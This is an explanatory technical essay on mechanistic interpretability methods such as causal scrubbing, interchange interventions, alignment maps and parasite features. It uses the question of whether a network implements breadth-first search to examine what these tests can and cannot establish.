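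How you remove the information also matters. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that replacing activations with zeros or averages can put a network into unnatural states, with unpredictable effects on its performance. It recommends instead copying in activations from a randomly chosen input, which have their usual distribution but no connection to the puzzle the network is working on.

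Activation patching usually means copying activations from one run into another, which is the part of an interchange intervention performed on the network, though some researchers also use the term for ablations. Patching alone can show where the network stores information that affects the answer, but testing a claim about what that information is requires an algorithm that predicts the answer after each swap. For example, in a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, patching a whole layer always produces the source answer, whatever algorithm the network runs.

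In causal scrubbing, you change everything that shouldn't matter if the claim is right, and check that performance stays the same. For the cell in the example, you could swap in activations from a graph with r → a → f → h → y. Its first frontier is also {a}, so the network should still answer x on the base graph. If the cell also held the final answer, the network would probably answer y instead. Scrubbing can therefore refute the claim that the cell holds *only* the frontier. It also replaces activations in the parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs, and continues back through the network in the same way. An interchange test doesn't intervene on those parts.

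*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that neither causal scrubbing nor the interchange test is simply stricter than the other. Causal scrubbing only makes replacements that keep the algorithm's variables at their current values. It therefore automatically accepts a proposal that a cell stores the entire input, because no other input has the same value and there is nothing to swap. An interchange test can reject this proposal, because if it were true, swapping in the cell from the source input would turn the base answer into the source answer. Scrubbing also compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas IIA checks each case separately.

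Scrubbing is also more demanding because it can test combinations of activations that an ordinary interchange cannot produce. When one part of a network feeds two others, scrubbing can give each of them that part's activation from a different input, whereas an ordinary interchange has to give both the same activation.

The interchange test is the most useful of these for a claim about search, because it checks whether the network continues correctly from a state it wouldn't have reached on its own. Scrubbing complements it well, especially for checking whether something outside the supposed search state also affects the answer.

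### What a finite sample leaves open

Exact abstraction covers every intervention on whole cells, alone or in combination, and the resulting values of all the algorithm's variables. In the version that *Causal Abstraction* uses for interchanges, each cell's function only has to handle activations that some input produces, so you don't have to consider arbitrary numbers. The number of cases still grows quickly. With three possible shapes in each of four positions, the same-or-different task has 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 swaps for each intermediate variable and 81³ = 531,441 for both together. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that tries them all on a handmade network.

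Even the chain puzzles with ten shuffled names are too numerous to test every interchange. There are 3,628,800 of them, so swapping a single frontier gives about 13 trillion pairs of base and source. Swapping two frontiers, each from a different source, gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

If 1,000 random pairs for one frontier all match, the result is still compatible with a mismatch rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 40 billion pairs. At a higher mismatch rate p, the chance of seeing no mismatches, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, would be below 5%. The 40 billion mismatches could all involve one type of puzzle on which the network does something else. The sample also gives no direct evidence about other kinds of graphs, such as ones with loops.

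Trying every pair would still not be enough, because IIA compares only the final answers. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev point out that an algorithm can contain variables that never affect its output, and the score doesn't show whether the network has them. For example, some versions of breadth-first search also record each node's parent. This record doesn't affect which candidate the root can reach, so swapping it never changes the algorithm's answer. If the network solves all the puzzles, you could pair the record with any cell that has no effect on the network's answer and get an IIA of 100%. To confirm that the network keeps track of parents, you would have to check that variable directly or give the network a task that depends on it, such as reporting the path.

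Refuting exact abstraction is much easier, since a single mismatch is enough, but the mismatch refutes it only for the alignment being tested. The network with the 20-degree rotation failed under one alignment and passed under another. To show that a network doesn't run breadth-first search at all, you would have to rule out every alignment you are willing to allow. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues treat abstraction under translation as necessary for running an algorithm, and leave open which alignment maps should count.

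## How many algorithms one network can be matched to

If every invertible alignment map counts, the interchange test becomes far too easy to pass.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues sum up the requirement of abstraction under translation as "no computation without abstraction". They are inclined to treat it as a sufficient condition for running an algorithm as well as a necessary one, at least for explaining one well-defined behavior, because a successful alignment shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. This opens the way to the following argument:

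1. A network implements an algorithm if some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network.
2. Any invertible function can serve as the alignment map.
3. If a network solves the task, is large enough, and loses no information about its input from layer to layer, such a map exists for every algorithm that solves the task.
4. The network therefore implements all of these algorithms.

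If the argument is sound, any network that picks the reachable candidate runs breadth-first search forward from the root and also backward from a candidate, whatever happens inside it. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because it makes claims about implementation true but uninformative.

### A circuit that skips the comparison

Geiger and colleagues give a small example based on the same-or-different task. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches). The circuit also has two internal units. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, while D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and D₁ affects nothing.

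An alignment map can still match this circuit to the algorithm. It sets B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to yes if D₁ and D₂ are equal and no otherwise. B₂ then always correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. The map is invertible because D₁ is B₁, and D₂ is yes exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so all four values are yes, and you copy in B₁ = no from a source. B₁ and B₂ now differ, so converting back gives D₂ = no. The circuit outputs no, as the algorithm does. The outputs also match for every other swap, so the circuit passes. But the two pairs were compared in the map, during the conversion back. Geiger and colleagues accept that many people would deny this circuit runs the algorithm.

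### Why a suitable map always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such maps exist very generally. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activations make the rest of the network give that answer.
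- The network has enough room. You can pair each variable of the algorithm with its own neuron, in an order that fits the order of the algorithm's steps, and still have a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task passes every interchange test on the network, including swaps of several variables at once. One assumption is that no layer loses information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies it with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision, and they found no collisions in the small networks they tested. The assumption that the network has room for the algorithm does exclude some algorithms, such as one whose steps form a longer chain than the network has layers.

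The proof goes through the network layer by layer, and the two graphs from the first interchange example are enough to show the idea:

graph 1: r → a → b → c → x and s → e → f → h → y

graph 2: r → e → f → h → y and s → a → b → c → x

The map re-expresses a layer's activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the graph. Suppose there are two coordinates, the first paired with the search state after one round and the second left over. Graph 1 becomes (1, 1) and graph 2 becomes (2, 2). Copying the paired coordinate from graph 2 into a run on graph 1 gives (2, 1). Neither graph produces this combination in an ordinary run, so the map can assign it to any unused activations. The proof works by choosing activations that make the remaining layers give the same answer as the algorithm does after the corresponding swap of its search state. That answer is always well defined, because (2, 1)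 records both the graph the search state came from and the graph the network is running on.

Forward search has the frontier {a} on graph 1 and {e} on graph 2, so swapping the frontier changes the answer on both. Backward search starts from x, follows edges in reverse, and answers x if it reaches r and y if it doesn't. After one round its frontier is {c} on both graphs, so swapping it doesn't change either answer.

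| Paired coordinate | Leftover coordinate | Answer under forward search | Answer under backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | x |
| 2 | 2 | y | y |
| 2 | 1 | y | x |
| 1 | 2 | x | y |

The network determines the first two rows, and the map fills in the other two. The same network therefore counts as a forward search under one map and a backward search under another. With more graphs, each mixed combination needs its own unused activations. There are always enough, because the combinations are countable and uncountably many activations lead to any given answer. In effect, the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

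### Matching networks before any training

The theorem doesn't establish how hard these maps are to find. To see whether training could produce them, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the alignment map and compared it with simpler maps, including rotations.

The experiment started with three-layer networks that solved the same-or-different task more than 99% of the time. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell sharply at the third layer when the map from network to algorithm was a rotation, but was close to perfect at every layer when the map was a reversible network. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights.

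The language-model results were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences about two people. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the correct completion is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet the flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size before any training. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage.

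These untrained models violate the theorem's last assumption, but the proof relies on that assumption only when a swap leaves the network in a state it could also reach without a swap. After any other swap, the map determines the answer, so an untrained network can still score highly.

Only the algorithm whose single variable is the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the reversible network was too small to use it. So a suitable map can exist and still be hard to learn. But when a flexible map does reach a high IIA, the score alone is very weak evidence about the network.

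Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If you allow only rotations, you may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way, but once you allow more complicated maps, you have no principled place to stop. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

### From rocks to neural networks

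Geiger and colleagues recount an older version of the triviality argument, about physical objects. An early theory held that an object runs a program if you can map its physical states to the program's states so that the two sequences correspond. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that this condition is much too easy to meet. Suppose a rock passes through five temperatures as it warms in the sun. You could label these {r}, {a}, {b}, {c} and {x}, and the rock would count as having run a breadth-first search.

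David Chalmers (1996) replied that a computation's state has several components. Each must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this test because no part of it holds the frontier in such a way that changing {a} to {e} would have led to y.

Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise, and many philosophers expected such requirements to block the triviality arguments. Geiger and colleagues therefore see the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of the same type. The network has a separate part for each variable and responds correctly to every swap, but the alignment map constructs those parts to fit the algorithm. The theorem makes it trivial to match a network that solves the task to a particular algorithm. The rock is still excluded because it doesn't take in graphs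 and give correct answers.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Rival explanations also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found large numbers of them when pairing variables with ordinary neurons, without transforming the activations. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Even a function this simple has many algorithms. You can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or you can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". They counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

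They looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Starting from an algorithm.** They took two of the formulas and tried every group of neurons that might hold the intermediate values. After they removed redundant matches, 159 had a perfect IIA, and both formulas were among them.
- **Starting from the network.** They searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. There were 535.8 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

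They repeated this with networks trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and that of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These figures exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, but didn't remove the problem.

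It's hard to say what these totals imply for search. They include the same algorithm matched to different neurons, as well as different algorithms. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so few swaps could refute a candidate. A pathfinding task with millions of graphs offers far more such swaps, but a pathfinding network also has many more neurons that an algorithm could be matched to. Méloux and colleagues don't expect a preference for simple explanations to decide between candidates, because they see no good reason to reject an entirely different explanation just for involving one extra neuron.

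### Allowing only simple maps

The most common response to the triviality argument is to reject its second premise and allow only rotations or other linear maps. Geiger and colleagues argue for this restriction on the grounds that later layers can easily read a variable that lies along a fixed direction in the activations, so a linear map is more likely to pick out something the network itself uses.

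The language-model experiments give this some support. In the model with 410 million parameters, rotations came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simplicity is not enough by itself, because even linear maps can match variables that a network doesn't use.

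The restriction can also hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues (2024), that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector stored which symbol it was, and its order of magnitude stored the position in the sequence. A search network could do something similar by adding up one vector per node, each scaled by the node's value. On graphs with equal edge costs, the backward frontier after k rounds is the set of nodes with value γ^k. But the same node can be on the frontier in one graph and behind it in another, and its vector points in the same direction in both, so no rotation could separate the frontier from the nodes visited earlier, even though the network stores the information needed to tell them apart.

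How well does the restriction separate forward from backward search? Take the network that Zhu and colleagues built by hand, whose continuous thought is a scaled sum of the vectors for all the nodes it has reached. After one step on graph 1, the thought combines r and a. It would be exactly the same on this graph:

r → a → b → h → x and s → e → f → c → y

The backward frontier here is {h}, whereas on graph 1 it is {c}. Copying {h} into a backward search on graph 1 would change the answer to y, because h leads back to s. Copying the thought into the network's run on graph 1 changes nothing, because the two thoughts are identical and any alignment map gives identical activations the same value. Copying the thought from graph 2, which combines r and e, makes the network reach y first, as would happen in forward search.

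In this case, restricting the alignment to the thought rules out backward search, even if any map is allowed. The theorem doesn't apply to the thought alone, because the thought has lost information about distant edges. Other positions in the network still store those edges, so if the alignment can use a whole layer, a flexible map could again match backward search. It therefore helps to fix both the class of maps and the location before looking for a match.

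A different approach is to make assumptions about how the network's variables influence one another. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, study systems in which all these influences pass through a few hidden factors. They also assume that each factor has "anchors", which are variables that influence only that factor or are influenced only by it. Under these assumptions, the higher-level model is unique apart from simple relabeling, and you can learn it from the system without proposing an algorithm first. Applied to search, this method might reveal a frontier nobody had thought to look for, but a trained network may not have such anchors.

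### Requiring predictions on new inputs

Another response is to require the match to hold on inputs that weren't used to find it, since a lookup table gives no answer for cases it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues tried this with the sentences about two people. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, the learned map's IIA was low.

The new inputs have to be different enough from those used to fit the map. Even in untrained models, the same flexible maps did well on unseen sentences as long as the names were familiar. Testing on randomly held-out graphs might therefore not expose a bad map if all the graphs share the same few layouts.

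Geiger and colleagues favor this response because they value algorithmic explanations mainly for the predictions they allow. In support, they cite language-model experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps. For example, a language model that can judge whether a price falls within a range may fail to do so when the price is in Turkish lira. The variables helped predict whether it would succeed, even for some variants that could be difficult for other prediction methods. Roughly, a model succeeds when it handles the new input with the procedure it already uses.

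You can use swaps on new graphs to tell forward search from backward search. The network's ordinary answers on those graphs don't help, because both algorithms always pick the reachable candidate. Suppose you learn one map for each algorithm from the same thousand graphs, then test both maps on graphs with new node names and longer chains. If only the forward map still predicts the results of swaps, that is good evidence for forward search. If both maps do, the network may keep both kinds of search state, as it would if it searched from both ends at once, or you may need inputs chosen to separate the two algorithms.

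### Accepting several correct descriptions

You could also accept the conclusion of the triviality argument and deny that it matters. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An explanation that lets you predict and control a network may not need to be unique.

This is reasonable for value iteration and backward breadth-first search on graphs with equal edge costs, because after every round you can convert either algorithm's state into the other's. It's less convincing for forward and backward search. After one round on graph 1, a forward search has visited r and a, while a backward search has visited x and c. You can't work out either set from the other without using the graph.

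Geiger and colleagues suggest reading the theorem more positively, as a recipe for controlling any successful network in terms of any suitable algorithm. But the recipe may be too complicated to carry out, and it is of little use for a map like the one in the proof, because building that map requires first working out what the algorithm would answer after each swap. Once you have those answers, you could make the network output them directly, without mentioning a frontier.

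Accepting every description would also make it impossible to say when two algorithms differ. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If any alignment is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions and implements forward search also implements backward search, so the two are equivalent among those networks. If the alignment must stay within the continuous thought, they are not equivalent, because the hand-built network implements one but not the other. So the idea that a network can have several correct descriptions is useful only once you have decided which alignments to allow.

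## Matches that pass the test through unrelated features

Allowing only linear maps keeps lookup tables out of the alignment, but a linear map can still combine two unrelated parts of a network. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for the result, a variable that passes the interchange test although the network doesn't use it.

### A neuron that does nothing

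In their thought experiment, a language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", and one direction in some layer's activations controls the choice. They then add a neuron to that layer that records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but has no outgoing connections. The new neuron can't influence the verb, and the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original.

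A rotation can make a model appear to choose verbs by the subject's gender when it uses only number. Suppose the model writes "are" when its number coordinate is above 0 and "is" when it is below, and singular subjects have a number coordinate of −0.5. Written as (gender, number), the activations are (−1, −0.5) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, −0.5) for "The woman next to the counter". If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one of the new coordinates is (gender + number)/√2, and copy that coordinate from the "woman" run into the "man" run, rotating back gives (0, 0.5). The model then writes "are", as predicted by an algorithm in which women take plural verbs.

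### What the map needs

Take an algorithm with one yes-or-no variable, and let h be a layer's activations. A unit vector D is a *discriminative direction* if there is a threshold δ > 0 such that

D · h > δ when the variable is "yes", and D · h < −δ when it is "no".

A unit vector S is a *steering direction* if there is a threshold σ > 0 such that the network outputs "yes" whenever S · h > σ and "no" whenever S · h < −σ. A map discovers a parasite feature when it passes the test by using D to move activations along S, even though D and S are causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues don't fully formalize "causally independent". They look for directions that concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and verb number, and check that moving along D doesn't shift the boundary along S where the output changes.

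Swapping one coordinate of a linear map changes the base activations to

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction the map reads from and w is the direction it writes to. A general linear map lets you choose these separately, provided that r · w = 1. If D and S are perpendicular, you can set r = D and w = D + λS, and make λ large enough to push the activations across the output boundary. The only risk is that a large λ also magnifies small differences between two "yes" inputs, so the inputs have to form fairly tight clusters along D. Under that condition, the algorithm always passes.

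A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't magnify anything. It can still find a parasite feature if D separates the inputs widely enough, as in the grammar example, where gender's values were 1 away from zero and number's were only 0.5 away.

### An invented maze network

The same thing could happen with search. For example, a network might turn left at a junction when its coordinate m is positive and right when m is negative. It computes m with a heuristic that compares straight-line distances to the goal. Another coordinate, u, is 1 if the left-hand path is actually shorter and −1 if the right-hand path is, which is the comparison a value map would supply. No later layer uses u. The test mazes have no long detours, so the heuristic always picks the correct turn.

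Let c = u and d = m − u. The map from (u, m) to (c, d) is linear and invertible. We pair c with the algorithm's variable for which neighbor has the higher value.

| Run | u | m | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base maze | 1 | 0.5 | left |
| Source maze | −1 | −0.5 | right |
| Base with the source's u copied in alone | −1 | 0.5 | left |
| Base with the source's c copied in | −1 | −1.5 | right |

The last swap keeps the base's d at −0.5, so m becomes −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 and the network turns right, as value iteration would. Swaps in the other direction work too, giving an IIA of 100%. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that a value map guides the network's moves.

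### Agreement and addition in real models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in ordinary language models. Their map rotates the whole layer and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

One search looked for a variable encoding an absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Using a map learned from 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others, it found such a variable in Pythia-1b. The search was repeated in two other models. The scores measure how far a swap shifts the odds between singular and plural verbs, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no shift. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 with this map and 2.03 with a rotation, which is less flexible. In GPT2-medium, the rotation did about as well as the map (2.53 against 2.46). For comparison,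 genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b scored 4.3.

Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, but the hypothesis in the addition case is plausible, which makes that case more worrying. Llama3.1-8b adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it may do this by storing whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations fail to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map finds one that works well.

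Three further checks suggest that it is a parasite feature:

- They moved the activations to points all over the plane of the two coordinates. The original sums fell into two clusters along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For genuine number agreement, each prompt already lay in the region that produces its own output.
- Removing both coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average.
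- The same carry information could be made to add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy.

I find the last of these the most telling.

Nobody thinks the model uses its carry to add 7, so a map that can make it do so is weak evidence that it uses the carry to add 10. The removal result is less decisive, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still carry ones in some other way, such as through a variable that no linear map can isolate.

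### The earlier dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a closely related problem, which they called an interpretability illusion, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their toy network turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x). It then outputs x, computed as 0 times the first activation, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first activation is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it never varies but would affect the output if it did.

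Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying the third activation from the source changes the output to 5, as it should. But copying along the direction halfway between the first two activations gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5, from 0 + 4 + 1.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task described earlier, in which the model must name which of two people receives something. They looked for a direction that records which name comes first, both in an MLP (a block of neurons that processes each position separately) and in the residual stream (the running total to which every block adds its output). The MLP's output weights map 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on its output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, and a value above 100% means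 that the preference reverses.

| What they copied | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, a component counts as "ignored" if it doesn't affect three attention heads known to handle the names. The effect of copying the MLP direction depends heavily on its ignored part, and copying the whole MLP activation has no such effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore concluded that the intervention had created a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

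Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the MLP direction had an IIA of only 4.2%, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often perform the same function together, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

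Wu and colleagues also argued that the test rejects good directions. In the toy network, they removed the ignored part of the third activation's direction, and the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. But this happens only if the remaining direction is left at its reduced length. If you rescale it to length 1, the output is 5, and the same is true of the supposedly illusory direction. The toy network has only one output, so it can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

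They are right about the more general point that a direction the network uses can have a part that later weights ignore. The two sides are also closer than the titles suggest, since Geiger is a co-author of the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published. Parasite features are harder to dismiss as a fact about geometry. Even if the discriminative direction serves some other purpose in the network and the steering direction is active in ordinary runs, the model doesn't use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

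### Activations that no input produces

Swaps can also put a network into states it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which all ordinary activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They show that swapping coordinates eventually produces points outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found shifts away from ordinary activations when they applied three common methods to real models.

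The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is pernicious, in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behavior in a way the test doesn't measure. Which applies depends on the claim. For search, some unusual states are unavoidable. For example, the interchange on the two chains combines the frontier {e} with a graph in which r leads to a, which no ordinary run does. But you can check whether the activations themselves look ordinary. In the maze example, m reached −1.5, although it is always 0.5 or −0.5 in normal runs.

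*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the size of each intervention's shift with the natural variation between inputs, which is a sensible standard. Grant and colleagues go further and penalize unusual activations while learning the map, which reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy. However, Sutter and colleagues point out that a parasite feature can move activations to values that are common for other inputs, so a check for unusual activations can miss it.

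### What the controls rule out

Repeating the whole alignment search on an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the map's flexibility. But a match through an unrelated feature can pass this control, because the feature may rely on a steering direction that only training produces. A narrower control randomizes only the suspect part of the network. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't be evidence of anything the MLP had learned.

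Testing on held-out inputs rules out a map that has memorized its examples, but not one that relies on unrelated features, if the new inputs have the same structure as the old ones. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make a review's subject (entertainment or food) control whether Llama3.1-8b called the review positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives the map had never seen, swaps still made the target label 37 times more likely relative to the other label. In the maze example, the test would need to include mazes with detours, where the straight-line heuristic differs from the true distance.

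A more direct test is to copy each direction alone. Copying only u leaves the maze network's turn unchanged, which counts against the claim that the network uses the recorded distance, unless it has a backup copy elsewhere. Copying only m changes the turn, but this shows only that m controls the move.

You can also check whether the link occurs in ordinary runs by comparing mazes that differ in u but not in the straight-line comparison. If m doesn't follow u in these mazes without any intervention, the map created the link. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output barely distinguished the two name orders normally but distinguished them strongly after the intervention. A correlation between u and m across all mazes would not be enough, because both usually point to the correct turn.

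Statistical bounds deal with a different problem, which is that a score from a limited number of swaps may be too high by chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts from a standard bound. With n random swaps, the true IIA lies within

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − α. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points either way. This holds only if you fix n in advance. If you keep checking the score and stop when it looks good, you need a bound that holds at every stopping point, and the simplest one widens the margin to 9.5 points. A method that adapts to how much the results vary needs far fewer swaps. In one experiment on a pruned image classifier, it took 64 instead of 1,141 to establish an accuracy of at least 90%.

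Asiaee also covers two practices that can distort a score. If you test more of the swaps that are likely to fail, you have to give those results less weight to recover the average for the original mix. If you test 15 layers and report the best, you can correct for this by dividing α by 15, which widens the fixed-sample margin from 4.3 to 5.7 points.

Any such bound applies only to the kind of swap you sampled. The same pruned classifier scored 99% when each coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped and 69% when the chance was 50%. A bound also doesn't show that the network uses the matched variable. With enough swaps, you could measure the IIA of the maze network's value map very precisely, even though the network chooses its turns by straight-line distance.

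## Matching search iterations to layers and recurrent steps

The interchanges so far have each swapped a single frontier or value. Claiming that a network runs a whole search also requires specifying where in the network each iteration happens.

### Unrolling the loop

Breadth-first search is a loop that overwrites the same two variables, the frontier and the visited set, in every round. But Sutter and colleagues define an algorithm as an acyclic causal model, in which no variable can depend on itself, even indirectly. You can meet this requirement by unrolling the loop, which means giving each round its own copy of the search state:

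S_0 = ({r}, {r})

S_(k+1) = expand(S_k, edges)

Here S_k is the pair (F(k), U(k)), and "expand" is the usual breadth-first update. After T rounds, the answer is whichever candidate is in U(T).

Geiger and colleagues model bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. Their model has variables for the list after each pass and for the individual comparisons. If you only care about the passes, you can marginalize the comparisons, which means dropping those variables and connecting the remaining ones directly. You can also drop whole rounds of a search. Without S_1 and S_3, a four-round search goes from S_0 to S_2 to S_4, so each step covers two rounds.

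The unrolled search is a chain, so S_3 depends on S_1 only through S_2. If you hold S_2 fixed and swap S_1, nothing later should change. A transformer that feeds its continuous thoughts back in as input may not follow this chain, because each new thought can depend directly on all the earlier ones. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that early thoughts directly affected several later ones, bypassing those in between. A chain would be the wrong causal model for such a network, even if every thought contained the right nodes.

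### Choosing a schedule

A schedule assigns each search state to a layer or recurrent step. It can't assign a later state to an earlier layer or step, because the network can't compute S_2 before S_1. If both states are in the same layer's output, overwriting S_1 there can't change S_2, since the layer has already computed both. The causal model can then keep only one of them.

Suppose a six-layer network has to find a target eight hops from the root. The table shows how many hops the network has covered after each layer under four possible schedules.

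| Schedule | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Two hops per layer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Doubling after a setup layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

A schedule of one hop per layer is too slow for problems that need more hops than the network has layers, so if the network solves them, we can rule out that schedule from its behavior alone. If a schedule assigns the same iteration number to two consecutive layers, the second layer does no search work and only passes the state on. We can test this, because swapping the state before or after that layer should have the same effect.

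Doubling changes what the network has to store, as well as the timing. If the network stores only that r reaches a and b, looking up the edges out of b extends the search by one hop. To jump from two hops to four, it must already have stored which nodes lie within two hops of b. It therefore needs a reachable set for every node, as in the merging procedure that Saparov and colleagues found. Swapping b's set would change the answer in a doubling network, whereas breadth-first search from r has no such variable.

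Being free to choose a schedule makes a match easier to find. There are 15 ways to place four states in six layers if each state gets its own layer, and 209 if up to three states may also be dropped. Trying all 209 schedules and reporting the best is like testing 209 hypotheses. With 1,000 swaps per schedule, the correction for multiple tests that Asiaee describes would widen the margin of error from 4.3 to 6.7 percentage points. This correction accounts only for chance variation in the sampling.

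Dropping intermediate search states from the causal model weakens the claim that the network runs the search. Geiger and colleagues point out that a causal model with two variables, an input that causes an output, can represent any behavior. If the model omits every state between the root and the answer, a match means only that the network solves the task.

It's best to choose the schedule on one set of graphs, fix it, and test it on others. If the timing is supposed to vary with path length, the rule for that also has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise you could pick a convenient layer for each graph after seeing the results.

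### One update rule or several copies

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, while each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own. Both can pass through the states S_0 to S_T, but the transformer needs a separate copy of "expand" in each layer that performs a search iteration. Some copies might work less well than others. The third, for example, might work only on the kinds of nodes that usually appear three hops out. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee a single rule either, because a recurrent network can keep a step counter in its activations and apply a different rule at each step.

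A time-shift test can check for reuse. You copy the search state from step t into step t + 1 of the same run, and see whether the network behaves as if it had taken one step fewer. Here is the prediction for the chain r → a → b → c → x when you copy the state from step 2 into step 3:

| Step | Ordinary frontier | Frontier after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a} | {a} |
| 2 | {b} | {b} |
| 3 | {c} | {b} |
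| 4 | {x} | {c} |
| 5 | empty | {x} |

After four steps, the shifted run should give the same output as an ordinary three-step run, which hasn't reached x yet. After a fifth step, the shifted run should output x. Copying the state from step 3 back into step 2 should make the network reach x a step early.

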